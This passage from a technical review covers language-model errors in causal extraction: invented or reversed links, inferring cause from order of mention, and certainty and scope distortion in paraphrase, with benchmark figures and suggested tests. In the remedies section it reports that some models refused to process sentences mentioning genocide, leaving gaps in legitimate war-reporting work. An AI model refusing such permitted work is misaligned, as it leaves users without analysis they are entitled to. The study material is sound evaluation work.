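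Stronger models do well on an easier version of the task. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage and asked them to choose the cause or effect of an event from five options. GPT-5 chose correctly 93.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 93.5%. When models answered wrongly, they mainly chose options that were true according to the passage but causally irrelevant to the question. In the running example, a model would make this error if it chose "the port authority closed Pier 4" as the reason for the collapse.

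Those scores don't show that the models would avoid adding causal links between unconnected events. Every *METER* question has a correct answer among the options, so a model never has to answer that the passage gives no cause, as it would for most pairs of events in a pipeline.

García Corral and colleagues came closer to testing it. They used 527 sentences from United Nations debates, about half of which contained a causal claim, and asked models whether each did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right 83% of the time, with balanced precision and recall. The researchers found no widespread causal hallucination, though Gemma 2 27B reported too many causal claims. GPT-4's poor result on EventStoryLine doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because the tasks differ. In this study, the models judged whether a sentence made any causal claim. In EventStoryLine, the model has to judge a particular pair of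 events, and a causal word in the sentence may connect two other events instead.

### Drawing the causal graph of a whole paper

The hardest test is also the closest to what a pipeline does. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) asked models to read an academic paper and produce its entire causal graph. To find papers with a graph that a person had already drawn, the researchers searched two open-access publishers for "causal loop diagram", a chart of how the parts of a system affect one another. Of 646 papers, they kept 292 that had a single usable diagram.

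Human annotators listed the arrows in each diagram. A second annotator redid 37 of the diagrams and agreed almost completely. Language models then cleaned up the papers' text and removed anything that would give the answer away, such as a table listing every link. The average paper had about 40,000 characters, 25 events or factors, and 37 links. Each model received the cleaned text and the number of factors to find.

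Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, did the grading. For precision, it gave credit to each factor or link that matched either the diagram or the text, with partial credit for loose matches. For recall, it looked for each item in the published diagram and gave more weight to the central ones. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1 | Precision of links | Recall of links | F1 for links, strict match with the diagram |
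|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.297 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.510 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The low F1 scores are mostly due to missing links. Saklad and colleagues found that 85 to 90% of the links that models produced had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33% matched a link in the diagram. The share with no support in the text, 10 to 15%, is a more useful measure of fabrication, but it is approximate because the judge was itself a model and "some support" includes weak matches. Different judges ranked outputs similarly, but the scores from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by about 0.12 on average.

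A paper on farming in China's Qinba Mountains explained that land and climate are the basic conditions for agricultural production, and its diagram showed rainfall, sunshine and arable land affecting grain output. DeepSeek-R1 left out rainfall and sunshine, connected arable land to cash crops instead of grain, and added a link from flexible loans to cash crops. The paper treated loans as part of a county's financial capital and didn't connect them with the choice of crop, though farmers might well find that link reasonable.

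Saklad and colleagues measured a text's explicitness as the share of the diagram's factors that it mentions, directly or indirectly. The average was 87.7%, and F1 fell by around half from the most to the least explicit papers. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which penalizes a model for leaving out a factor that appears in the diagram but not in the text, even though the omission is faithful to the text. The explicitness measure also covers only factors, so a text can mention two linked factors and count as explicit without stating the link between them.

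The researchers conclude that the main weakness is causal reasoning rather than finding the factors, because giving Claude Opus 4.5 the correct names raised its score only from 0.535 to 0.551. That comparison is doubtful because the first score includes credit for factors, partial matches and links that only the text supports, while the second counts exact links. The strict score for links without the names was 0.297, so the names seem to have helped a lot, although this score and the 0.551 are still calculated differently. Finding and naming the right events may therefore be a larger part of the problem than the study suggests.

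These models, which date from late 2025, are the newest in any of the studies here. Later models may do better, but these results don't show by how much.

### Why models add links

Gao and colleagues suggest that models infer unstated causal links because writers often report that one event led to another but rarely report that two events were unrelated. The training text therefore contains many examples of "causal" and few of "not causal". Zhao, Yan and Hu repeat this explanation and point to cue words such as "lead to" and "therefore". The evidence for it is indirect. Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT did better when the causal wording was explicit, and Zhao, Li and colleagues read GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and found that it treated events mentioned together as causally linked.

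Training text can't fully explain the bias, because Qwen2.5-14B presumably learned from much the same kind of writing and errs in the other direction. Later training probably matters too. Gao and colleagues thought that ChatGPT's upgrades might have made its over-linking worse, and Zhao, Yan and Hu suggest that training a model to follow instructions can make it more cautious. Qwen2.5-14B's bias reversed after it learned from DeepSeek-R1, which is the clearest sign that later training can have this effect.

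Another explanation is that models fill in causes from background knowledge. García Corral and colleagues tested whether models took causal claims from the sentence or from memory, using 50 sentences of known fake news and 50 about events after the models' training data ended. Models relying on memory should have done badly on the recent events, but most did not. Compared with the UN sentences, F1 fell by 5 points for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama 3.1 405B, though it fell by 17 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On fake news, GPT-4o again lost 5 points, but Llama 3.1 405B lost 40. In many of the failures, the models gave empty answers or objected to the content, so their knowledge or safety training led them to miss links that the sentences stated.

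This doesn't rule out background knowledge as a source of fabricated links. Testing that would require texts that mention two events with a well-known causal connection but don't connect them. *METER* has no such texts because it excludes every pair that any of three models considered causal without seeing the passage. High scores on it show that models can find a link when background knowledge doesn't help, but not whether they can ignore a link that background knowledge suggests. Suitable test items would be easy to write. For instance, a report could say that a town raised its cigarette tax and, in an unrelated paragraph, that smoking fell.

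The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy, and the evidence for this is more direct. Zhao, Li and colleagues inserted false hints, telling models that a non-causal pair was causal or the reverse. Accuracy dropped sharply for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on causal pairs fell to as low as 1% when it was told there was no link. Fine-tuning on reasoning seems to protect models somewhat, since Zhao and Yan's small model lost only about three points of mean accuracy under similar hints.

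A sensible builder wouldn't write an outright false hint into a prompt, but ordinary prompts can contain milder ones. The question "What caused the crane to collapse?" presupposes that the passage gives a cause, and a model could easily pick the closure. Asking "Does the passage present anything as a cause of the collapse?" avoids that presupposition. An output format can also presuppose a link, for example by requiring every record to have two events and a choice between "causes" and "caused by". Zhao, Yan and Hu conclude that researchers have still not studied the causes of causal hallucination enough, which seems fair.

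### Remedies

Asking a model to reason step by step has had conflicting results. Gao and colleagues found that it could make ChatGPT's over-linking worse. In the test by Zhao, Li and colleagues, it moved GPT-3.5 Turbo from over-linking (+4.2) to under-linking (−46.5) on the shortest texts. More structured methods have done better, though they usually miss some true links as a result.

*SERE* puts two worked examples in the prompt, one causal and one not. It chooses examples that resemble the new case in structure rather than topic. It compares the grammar of the sentences and the route between the two events in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts. It also has a model sort the causal relation into a pattern, such as a direct link or a chain through a third event. On EventStoryLine, GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 42.3% with no examples to 46.6% with random ones and 49.9% with *SERE*,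 so having any examples accounts for much of the gain. Gao and colleagues had found that examples could make ChatGPT's over-linking worse. *SERE* deliberately balances causal and non-causal examples, which may be why it had more success. The method needs a stock of labelled cases.

Zeng and colleagues instead break the decision into smaller questions. For each pair, a model estimates which event came first, whether the first was necessary for the second, and whether it was sufficient. It also rates how strongly the events depend on each other. If the events share a sentence, the model looks for causal wording; if they don't, it checks whether both mentions refer to the same event. A formula combines the answers into a score for each direction, and the pair counts as causal only if a score passes a threshold.

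The table compares each method with a plain prompt on Causal-TimeBank.

| Method | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched examples (Hao and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% → 13.8% | 80.5% → 36.3% |
| Matched examples (Hao and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.7% → 9.9% | 95.6% → 69.9% |
| Smaller questions (Zeng and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 15.4% → 38.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| Smaller questions (Zeng and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 | 20.5% → 42.5% | 69.8% → 68.6% |

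The smaller questions look much better, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ even for the same model. Zeng and colleagues' plain prompt asked about each pair in both orders and accepted a link only if the answers agreed, which may have already removed some false links. They also averaged over five random samples of a tenth of the collection, each with perhaps 30 causal pairs. Their average F1 for GPT-4o-mini is 33.6%, while the average precision and recall in the table would give about 49%. A gap that wide means results varied a lot between samples.

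Zhao, Li and colleagues instead ask whether the earlier event brought about the later one, and then whether the later one would still have happened without it, with everything unrelated held fixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-14B, which have opposite biases, each answer both questions five times. The pair is labelled causal if the later event comes out as more likely with the earlier one than without it. Across the three text lengths, the average gap between the two accuracies was 11.6 points and the overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 28.7 points and 69.1% when the two models simply voted.

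The method requires 20 answers per pair of events, or 15,600 for a document with 40 events. It can also make the output less faithful to the source. Whether the crane would have collapsed if Pier 4 had stayed open can't be determined from the passage. A model that tries to answer will have to use background knowledge, and could add a link that is true but unsupported by the text. For a pipeline that reports what a document claims, I would rather ask whether the text presents the first event as a reason for the second.

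That suggests a simpler remedy, which is to make the model quote the words that make the link causal. None of these studies tested this rule by itself. The closest is Zeng and colleagues' method, which searches for causal wording and raises a pair's score if the words it finds are in the text. Without such wording, the pair only misses the increase, whereas a strict quotation rule would reject the link. For the closure and the collapse, the best quotation a model could give is "Two days later", which a reviewer can quickly see isn't causal. The rule would also reject the implied link from the collapse to the union's refusal. A builder who wants to keep such links could label them "implied" and store the sentences behind them, so that a reviewer can check them separately. The quotation shouldn't have to match an annotator's exactly, because models have difficulty identifying where a cause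 or effect begins and ends. GPT-4, the best model on that task in García Corral and colleagues' study, reached an F1 of only 64%.

The model needs the option to answer "no link", just as it needs "not stated" for an empty slot in an event record. But this answer can hide other problems. Qwen2.5-14B answered "no link" when it was uncertain, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o returned empty results for two fake-news sentences that contained explicit causal wording. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 405B refused to process sentences that mentioned genocide, which would be a serious gap in a pipeline that processes war reporting. The output format should therefore have separate values for "no link", "cannot tell" and "refused".

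## Reversed cause and effect

A model can find a real causal link, quote the right words for it and still record it backwards. The last sentence of the pier passage is a likely place for this error because it names the effect before the cause: "Shipments were delayed because the dockworkers' union refused to work near the site." The faulty output reversed this link, and a reviewer who only checks that the passage contains a causal word such as "because" would miss the error. The reversal changes who was responsible, since the output presents the union's refusal as a reaction to a delay that had some other cause.

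Many scores would not detect a reversal of cause and effect. Tests of event causality identification often ask only whether two events are causally related, so "yes" is correct whichever event the model takes to be the cause. The Causal Hallucination Rate is calculated from such answers, and an undirected score for a causal graph counts a link as correct in either direction. A score that checks direction can still overstate a model's ability if most test sentences name the events in the same order. For example, if 80 of 100 labelled links come from sentences that name the cause first, a model that always treats the first event mentioned as the cause would get 80 directions right.

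### Order of mention

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reverse cause and effect when a story tells events out of order. They started with chains of events, such as an art exhibition that led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. A language model turned each chain into a short story that stated every link. Forward stories followed the causal order, while reverse stories began with the last event and worked back. Researchers who had not seen the chains reconstructed them correctly from 98% of a sample of 100 stories, so people could follow the text.

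GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B then answered questions about whether one event in a story had caused another, directly or through other events. GPT-4o did very well on forward stories. On reverse stories, it often took the event mentioned earlier as the cause, and its accuracy fell further as the causal chains got longer. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference, even though one of the examples was in reverse order.

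Two studies from 2025 found the same weakness in shorter texts. In *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025), seven models had to choose the connective that best joined two sentences: "so", "because", "then" or "after". Even the best model struggled to reach 80% accuracy, and the order of the events strongly affected the results. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on texts written in two versions, one with the cause first and one with the effect first. Some of the models did significantly worse with the effect first, especially when the causal wording was less explicit, such as "stem from" or "contribute to". The union sentence uses "because", so by this measure it is one of the easier cases. Wu and colleagues also added irrelevant material and intermediate events to make the task harder,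 so the drop in performance may be smaller in plain sentences.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so a builder using a newer model will probably have to measure order effects directly.

Training can easily produce this habit. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 36,000 invented scenarios that stated only the order in which numbered events happened. They then gave the model three options: X caused Y, Y caused X, or neither caused the other. They worded the first option in two equivalent ways.

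| Training sentences | Model chose "X causes Y" | Model chose "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| X named first, as in "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y named first, as in "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned which event the sentences mentioned first, but not which happened first. Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did the same. Reversing the order of mention in just 10% of the training sentences was enough to weaken this tendency.

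This experiment is about what a model learns in training, which may differ from how it processes a passage in a prompt. It is most relevant to people who fine-tune extractors, because a training set of mostly cause-first sentences could teach the model to rely on the order in which events are mentioned.

### Cause inferred from sequence

Correcting for order of mention exposed another error. Joshi and colleagues trained the models on sentences that named the events in mixed order, so that only the stated order in time was informative. All three sizes of model then inferred more often than chance that the earlier event had caused the later one, and the larger models did so more. The inference was true, because the tested pairs were cause and effect in the hidden graph behind the scenarios, but the training sentences gave no grounds for it. When the researchers added explicit statements about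 which events did and did not cause others, the model more often answered "no causal relation" for pairs it had seen only in time order.

*ExpliCa* similarly found that models tend to mistake temporal relations for causal ones. In the pier passage, this tendency would lead a model to claim falsely that the closure caused the collapse.

The order of events can also help a model avoid reversed links, since an effect doesn't normally come before its cause. After training on sentences that put X before Y in time, Llama 2 7B correctly rejected Y as a cause of X in 76.85% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

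A pipeline can apply the same rule in ordinary code by flagging any link whose effect has an earlier date than its cause. This check would catch a claim that Wednesday's collapse caused Monday's closure. It doesn't help with the union sentence, which dates neither the refusal nor the delay. The pipeline should flag links rather than delete them, because people sometimes act in anticipation of an event. For example, a port may close the day before a storm, and a report may reasonably give the storm as the reason.

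### Beliefs about direction

Models also have background beliefs about which events cause which. Two studies measured these by asking about causal links without supplying a source text.

In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) took 276 cause-effect pairs from online arguments about climate change and had nine models fill in the steps between each cause and its effect. They then asked each model to judge the links it had produced, both as written and with cause and effect reversed. The models accepted most of the original links, but also about half of the reversed ones.

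Answering "yes" to both directions can be right when no passage specifies one. For example, air pollution harms trees, and losing trees can lead to soil erosion that pollutes water. Similarly, melting ice leads to warming, which melts more ice.

The same study compared "Does A cause B?" with "Is B caused by A?", which mean the same thing but name the events in opposite order. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, disagreement between the two wordings ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for the original links and from 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed ones. Allein and colleagues attribute this to reliance on word position. However, they asked each question only once, so some of the disagreement may come from answers about the reversed links that would vary even if the same wording were repeated.

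In August 2026, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, published a much larger test. They took six published causal graphs and asked 12 open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, whether each variable directly caused each of the others. The models wrongly reported a direct link for:

- 36.0% of reversed pairs, where the graph has the link in the opposite direction;
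- 40.0% of indirect pairs, where the first variable affects the second only through others;
- 28.2% of other pairs without a direct link.

The prompts gave the subject of the graph and the names of the variables, often with definitions, but no text stating the links between them. These rates therefore measure the models' background beliefs, not how often a model will reverse a link stated in a text. They also depend heavily on Munin1, a medical graph with 186 variables and code-like names, which accounts for about 84% of the 2.4 million answers. The differences between the categories are more reliable than the rates. Models made more errors on indirect pairs than on other pairs in all six graphs, and more on reversed pairs than on other pairs in five.

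In the pier passage, linking corrosion directly to the injuries would skip the collapse and present an indirect cause as a direct one. Whether that is an error depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues counted only direct causes, while Yamin and colleagues accepted indirect ones, so a prompt should specify which kind to extract. Storing direct links is usually better, because code can follow a chain from corrosion to injuries but can't recover a step the model left out.

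Filtering by the models' stated confidence would not have removed the reversed links, because the models gave 84.6% of the false links on reversed pairs a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Agreement across differently worded prompts looked more useful. For the larger models, keeping only links with at least 80% agreement raised precision from 25.0% to 33.1% and left the overall F1 almost unchanged.

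Kumar and colleagues also tried a single question with three options: A causes B, B causes A, or no direct link. This prevents a model from accepting both directions, but it didn't reliably produce better graphs. On Munin1, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B missed every link in which the second variable listed was the cause. Anyone who uses this format should ask each question twice, once with the events in each order.

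### Extracting the graph first

Yamin and colleagues largely removed the effect of order by having GPT-4o arrange all the events of a story into a causal chain and reading the answers off the chain, instead of asking about one pair at a time. This worked as well on reverse stories as on forward ones. But when they gave the model both the chain and the story and asked about pairs again, the improvement on reverse stories disappeared. The researchers suggest that building the chain makes the model work through the whole story, and that it returns to the shortcut when it is given the story again.

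Extraction also helped when a story contradicted the model's background knowledge. For this test, the researchers used causal relations from CauseNet, a collection drawn from Wikipedia and other web pages. They either had a model write the stories or joined existing sentences. All the stories were in forward order, so order of mention could not explain the errors. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

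| Stories | Link fits background knowledge? | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Yes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | No | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Joined from existing sentences | Yes | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Joined from existing sentences | No | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also reached 93.2% in the hardest condition when the answers came from the chain, compared with 48.8% for direct questions.

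However, the comparison favours extraction. The extraction prompt listed every event and told the model to put them all in a single chain, so the model could get the order wrong but could not leave out a link. A model answering a direct question could also wrongly say there was no link. In a real pipeline, nobody supplies a list of events known to belong to one chain.

Some of the joined stories also have doubtful answers. One combines a sentence about a bully's anger at rejection with another about lenders rejecting loan applications, and its answer key lists bankruptcy as a cause of the anger. A model that answered "no" would be marked wrong, even though "no" is the better reading of the text.

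Extraction brought no significant improvement for stories in which one cause had several effects or several causes shared an effect. The pier passage is an example of the first kind if the collapse caused both the injuries and the union's refusal.

The results still support having the linking stage read the whole passage and list its links, with separate slots for cause and effect. If a later step asks about a single link with the source text in the prompt, that question may bring back the shortcut. A disagreement about direction should therefore send the link to a reviewer instead of automatically overwriting the first answer.

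### Testing both orders

A builder can look for order effects with a set of sentences whose causal links people have already labelled. The test has three steps.

1. Write each sentence with the cause first and with the effect first.
2. For each version, ask whether the text presents the first event as a cause of the second, and then whether it presents the second as a cause of the first.
3. Count a contradiction when the model accepts both directions for one version, or changes its answer to the same question between versions.

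The cause-first version of the union sentence is "Because the dockworkers' union refused to work near the site, shipments were delayed." It keeps "because", since changing it to "so" would test the connective as well as the order. The verb forms should also stay the same. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) explain that people are more likely to connect a later noise with someone who "was washing the dishes" than with someone who "washed the dishes". In their tests, models handled the unfinished form much less reliably than people did.

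The table shows the answers that different habits would produce. "R→D" asks whether the refusal caused the delay, and "D→R" asks the reverse.

| What the answers follow | Effect first: R→D | Effect first: D→R | Cause first: R→D | Cause first: D→R | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "because" | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Order of mention | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| A link in either direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
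| Knowledge that refusing to work delays cargo | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0 |

Both habits that produce contradictions result in 50% accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The share of sentences with all four answers correct is more informative; it would be one in 16 with random guessing. Repeating some questions unchanged shows how many contradictions are due to random variation.

As the last row of the table shows, the test's main weakness is that a model can get every answer right by ignoring the sentence and relying on background knowledge. To catch this, the builder can add a sentence that states the less expected direction, such as "The dockworkers' union refused to work near the site because shipments were delayed." The same model would get all four answers wrong, still without contradicting itself, so the builder has to compare the answers with the labels as well as count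 contradictions.

Event pairs with no causal link need a separate test. One version of a text could say that the port authority closed Pier 4 on Monday and a crane collapsed on Wednesday, and the other could mention the collapse first but keep the dates. The model should answer "no" when asked whether either event caused the other. If it names the closure as the cause in both versions, it is inferring cause from chronological order. If it names whichever event the text mentions first, it is relying on the order of mention.

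Some passages describe feedback loops, for which "yes" is correct in both directions. The builder should label these passages separately so that the two "yes" answers don't count as a contradiction.

A failed test also doesn't show why the model failed. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 80 questions whose stated evidence contradicted common sense, for example by describing a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered only 35% to 53% correctly, but a simple classifier could recover the right answer from each model's internal activity at least 96.9% of the time. The models had encoded the evidence but often failed to use it in their answers. Ding and Zhang trace the problem to verbal output in general, so replacing "yes" and "no" with another format may not fix it. In a pipeline, the wrong answer still counts as an error because the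 next stage receives only the output.

Yes-or-no questions also can't reveal mistakes in how the pipeline records a link, such as writing "causes" where the format needs "caused by". To find these, the builder should run both versions of each sentence through the linking stage and compare the records. For the union sentence, both records should list the refusal as the cause.

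## Changes of meaning in paraphrase

A pipeline that has recorded the right events, actors and causal links can still change their meaning when it paraphrases them. Four kinds of change need separate checks. The examples below are invented, and only the first source sentence comes from the pier passage.

| What changes | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The regulator said corrosion may have contributed to the collapse. | The regulator said corrosion contributed to the collapse. |
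| Scope | Twelve of the 40 cranes inspected had corroded bolts. | Port cranes have corroded bolts. |
| Kind of relation | Faults were more common in cranes near the water. | Being near the water causes faults in cranes. |
| Stance | The union opposed reopening the pier. | The union raised questions about reopening the pier. |

A paraphrase can change a claim's scope, which is the range of people, things or occasions it covers. It can also turn an association, where two things tend to occur together, into a cause, or change the stance, which is the side that a text or someone quoted in it takes. Rewriting a sentence in the passive can remove the actor, but that is an omission.

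### Certainty distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, made the most detailed measurements of changes in certainty. They define two quantities:

> Certainty difference = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source
>
> Certainty Distortion = share of rewrites whose certainty difference is not zero

A positive difference means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. In one of their examples, Gemini paraphrased a study's statement that happiness about having a child "may be" strongest at first, changing "may be" to "is".

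Scoring each text separately worked badly. Existing classifiers gave nearly the same score to a sentence with "suggested" and a version with "strongly support". The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts. They labelled them Text A and Text B, without indicating which was the source, and required the model to explain its reasoning before choosing from a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They then repeated the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If both verdicts favoured the same text, they used the weaker verdict. They counted the pair as unchanged if the verdicts favoured different texts.

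To validate this judge, the researchers recruited 138 people and excluded nine for poor-quality responses. The remaining 129 each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. The researchers then measured how well each person's ratings matched the average of the others' ratings, using a rank correlation on which 1 is a perfect match. People averaged 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47, so the judge's ratings matched the group's more closely than a typical member's did.

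The main test used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. Five models paraphrased all the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones for *The New York Times*, and simplified the medical ones for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
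|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

News rewriting distorted meaning the most. Claude and Gemini often replaced phrases such as "these studies provide evidence that" with "scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's verbs.

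Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. But on the scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 made about as many changes in each direction, and on the X-ray sentences, Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them. Shortening explains part of the tendency to strengthen claims, because cutting "may" or "the evidence suggests" makes a sentence both shorter and more certain. But several models still strengthened the claim in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

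Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, a smaller share than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two were almost level on X-ray paraphrases, at 27.4% and 29.1%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1% of its news rewrites, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano. Repeated paraphrasing made the X-ray sentences steadily more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite.

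Rates were lower when models rewrote whole documents. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2 to 5% of the sentences in X-ray reports. These figures are less reliable because the judge also had to match each claim to its counterpart, and the researchers did not validate that step against human ratings.

### What low agreement does to these rates

The people who rated the pairs often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only about 0.25. Outperforming a typical rater is therefore a modest achievement for the judge, and its judgment on any single pair is weak evidence. The average rating is more stable than the alpha suggests, because each pair had about 11 raters and some of their individual differences cancel out.

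The overall rates depend heavily on how small a difference counts as distortion. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the distortion rate in news rewriting fell from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%. Most of the distortions in the overall rates are therefore slight differences, which people are likely to disagree about.

The judge also raises false alarms. In a preliminary test, it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs written to express the same certainty. That test used a simpler scale and only scientific sentences, so the number is a rough guide, but it makes the lowest rates hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% on simplified X-ray sentences may be mostly false alarms. False alarms can't explain the higher rates. News stories written by people about the same findings had a rate of 23.9% by the same method, about half the lowest rate for any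 model's news rewrites. An older type of classifier gave rates of 28.7% to 41.8% for the models' news rewrites.

The tendency of models to strengthen claims is better supported than the exact rates. When only clear differences counted, four of the five models still strengthened news claims more often than they weakened them. The older classifier also found more strengthening than weakening for most models. An auditor who repeats this test should get several ratings for each pair and report slight and clear changes separately.

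In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used word lists and rules to find 9,184 medical findings in 1,200 clinical documents and sort them into five levels of certainty, including "certain absent", "probable", "possible" and findings that a doctor only planned to check. GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarised the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. When a finding appeared in the output, it kept its original level only 34 to 46% of the time. In 38 to 45% of cases, the model dropped the qualifying words and stated the finding as definite.

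Those figures probably overstate the losses. More than a third of the labelled findings are plain denials such as "no pneumonia", and models are unlikely to have turned these into diagnoses so often. Some of the apparent losses may be rewordings that the matching missed. The rules also made mistakes in the source documents, where two reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. When asked directly, Gemini identified the level correctly 78.4% of the time, so failure to understand hedges can't explain most of the losses.

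### Conclusions broader than the source

A rewrite can keep every hedge and still claim more than its source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles, and looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion.

The most common change was to drop the limits on who or what a result covered. A trial had found that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the comparison and the time limit. Models also changed the past tense to the present, which turned a trial's finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats into a general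 claim that it "does not". They also turned findings into advice. One abstract said its results had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

The table shows what share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts broadened a conclusion in at least one of these ways when the abstract had not. The second column is for a plain request, and the third is for a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

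| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles for which *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest written by medical experts, had published its own summaries. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Odds compare the summaries that have a broad conclusion with those that don't, so the models were not necessarily 4.85 times as likely to include one. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' would. The experts were also writing for other experts, so the models might do better in a comparison with university press offices.

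Some of these changes would not mislead anyone. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract had "was associated", but it kept the patient group and the comparison. Many readers would accept that as ordinary summary style, yet it counts the same as the dulaglutide example. Tense can matter more in a pipeline that reports events. "The union refuses to work near the site" implies that the refusal continues, which is not stated in the pier passage.

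*Generics in science communication* (2026) raises a related concern that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who reported them would accept. An auditor can test this by asking someone who knows the source whether they would accept the rewritten sentence.

### Correlation rewritten as causation

Models can also invent a cause while rewriting, even if the causal links they were given are correct. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,000 abstracts about accidental correlations, such as one between clean air in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. Three models wrote a headline for each abstract, first as a journalist and then as a researcher announcing the result on a university website. Human annotators sorted the headlines, and the table gives the share that claimed a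 cause, including hedged claims such as "might be affecting".

| Model | As a journalist | As a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

An earlier study found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people, which is roughly in the same range as the models. However, the press releases covered different research, and the models wrote only headlines, which have little room for qualifications.

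Some of the causal headlines may have been faithful, because certain abstracts used causal wording themselves. Of Claude's headlines for those abstracts, 71.7% were purely correlational, compared with 84.1% for abstracts without such wording. More worryingly, GPT-4o mini's journalist headlines were slightly more likely to claim a cause when an abstract explicitly said that correlation does not imply causation than when it used causal wording. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose absurd pairs, so the results may not carry over to plausible ones, such as a link between overtime and accidents. These models are also about two years old.

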